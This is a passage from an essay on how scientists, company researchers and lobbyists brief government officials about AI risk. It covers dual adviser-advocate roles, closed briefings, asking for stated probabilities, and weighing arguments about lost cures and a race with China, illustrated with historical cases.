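The United Nations now has an arbiter too, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, mainly in an annual summary report that the panel presents to governments at a UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a safeguard often fails but not that they should ban the product. If its members began recommending particular laws, governments that opposed those laws would have a reason to ignore its findings.

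Company researchers are the most difficult case because they often know more about a model than anyone else but also work for the business that sells it. When Anthropic's executives showed a House committee how the Mythos model finds software vulnerabilities, they were the best people to explain the technology but some of the least suitable to judge whether the country needed Anthropic's help. An official can ask company researchers for their valuable data while treating them as advocates.

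### People who hold two roles

Many of the most knowledgeable people in AI are both advisers and advocates. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts summarise the evidence on AI risks without recommending policies. He has also signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

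There is nothing wrong with holding both roles. A rule against it would force the best-informed scientists either to keep quiet about their fears or to stop advising, and officials would lose something either way. But if Bengio presents the report to a minister and she asks what she should do, he should say that his answer is his own opinion and that some of the report's contributors would disagree. The many other people who worked on the report also help, since they can object if it starts to read like advocacy.

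Switching between adviser and advocate causes more trouble when each audience sees only one role. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande alarmed White House officials with a box of test tubes, and months later he gave senators a written statement full of caveats about the same danger. The White House officials needed those caveats at least as much as the senators did.

Government scientists also have employers, who may want them to sound less alarmed. In *Climate Surprises* (1989), Hansen tells a Senate subcommittee that he is giving his team's scientific conclusions, "not necessarily NASA policy". He made the distinction because the White House's budget office had altered his written testimony to make those conclusions sound less reliable, and he told the senators so. An official who had only the edited version would have mistaken the administration's caution for Hansen's. An institute that tests AI models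 should therefore be able to publish its results without a minister's approval.

### How officials differ from other audiences

Officials can protect themselves in ways the public can't. They expect lobbyists to be one-sided, they have staff who can check a claim, and they often hear from the other side the same week. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that in a personal briefing they can also ask the speaker to clarify, whereas a member of the public has to guess.

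They should use that opportunity to ask for numbers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". They had all approved that wording without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. When Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what probability they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Concern can be as ambiguous as words, because people may worry about a harm that is likely or one that is unlikely but severe. In 2005, before a meeting about avian flu, researchers asked the participants how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said around 10%. The technology experts gave higher figures, probably because they had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the virus was likely to spread. The health experts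 were worried because they expected the virus to kill about 15% of those it infected. Officials may misread an AI researcher's visible fear in the same way unless she tells them how likely she thinks the harm is.

Advisers can make such questions easier to answer. *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* suggests that authors state what they know, what they don't know, how further research could help, and what people could do in the meantime to stay safe. A two-page note under those four headings would be more useful to most officials than another demonstration.

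Being able to ask questions doesn't fully protect an official, because she might not want to check a one-sided briefing that supports a bill she already likes. Staff and rival lobbyists can help only if they find out what the speaker told her. Because she decides on behalf of other people, the speaker should still give her an account that she could defend to them.

### Closed sessions

Officials briefed in a closed session often don't find out that experts dispute what they are told. Before the Senate voted in October 2002 to authorise war with Iraq, about 75 senators received a classified briefing. Senator Bill Nelson later said he was told there that Iraq could use drones to attack the US east coast with chemical or biological weapons. He voted for the war. He said he learned only afterwards of a vigorous dispute among the intelligence agencies, in which the Air Force's intelligence staff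 had rejected the claim. The people who could have corrected the briefing either weren't in the room or didn't speak up.

In a closed session, a presenter can show how a dangerous model works without teaching the public to copy it, and a legislator can ask a basic question without the clip appearing on the news. The House session in April 2026, at which members questioned AI models that had no safeguards, may have been more useful for being private. But members described it to reporters immediately afterwards, so the public heard about their alarm without seeing the evidence for it.

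Metzen, in *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency*, distinguishes between merely disclosing information, making it publicly accessible, and adding ways for others to criticise it, and warns that each can backfire. A closed demonstration can't be fully public, but organisers can still arrange for criticism. They could invite an independent expert with a security clearance to question the presenters in front of the members. They could also leave the committee a written record of the models, prompts and number of attempts, so that staff could repeat the test. If they refuse both, members should treat the session as advocacy, whatever the presenters' titles.

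### Lost cures and defeat by China

People who oppose regulation make vivid appeals too, and these deserve the same scrutiny. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". A legislator who hears this from a dying patient's family will find it very hard to vote for a testing rule.

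The patient's story is real evidence that people need new treatments. It doesn't show that the rule would delay one. To estimate how many deaths the rule would cause through a delay, an official could calculate:

expected deaths = lives the treatment saves per year × delay in years × chance that the rule delays it

Suppose the treatment would save 12,000 lives a year and the rule would hold back a new AI model for a month. If the rule were certain to delay the treatment by a month too, 1,000 more people would die. But a treatment usually spends years in clinical trials, and researchers might get access to the model before its public release. If the chance of that delay is only 5%, the expected loss is 50 lives. That is still a serious loss, and an honest supporter of the rule should include it when she describes the lives that testing could save.

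An official's own adviser owes more than a lobbyist does. A lobbyist can present only the patient whose case best supports his position, provided that everyone knows whom he represents. A health ministry's chief scientist who presented the same patient would also have to tell legislators how likely the delay was and mention patients whom an untested system might harm.

The fear of losing to China also needs to be broken into specific questions. An official can ask how far ahead American companies are, how much a particular rule would slow them down, and what China would gain in that time. The answers matter because advocates sometimes describe the race as close or lopsided depending on which suits their argument. In 2025 Lutnick described DeepSeek as trailing far behind American companies. A month of testing could have threatened America's lead only if he had greatly overstated it.

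Officials have misjudged a race before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength came from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which meant that the gap was in America's favour.
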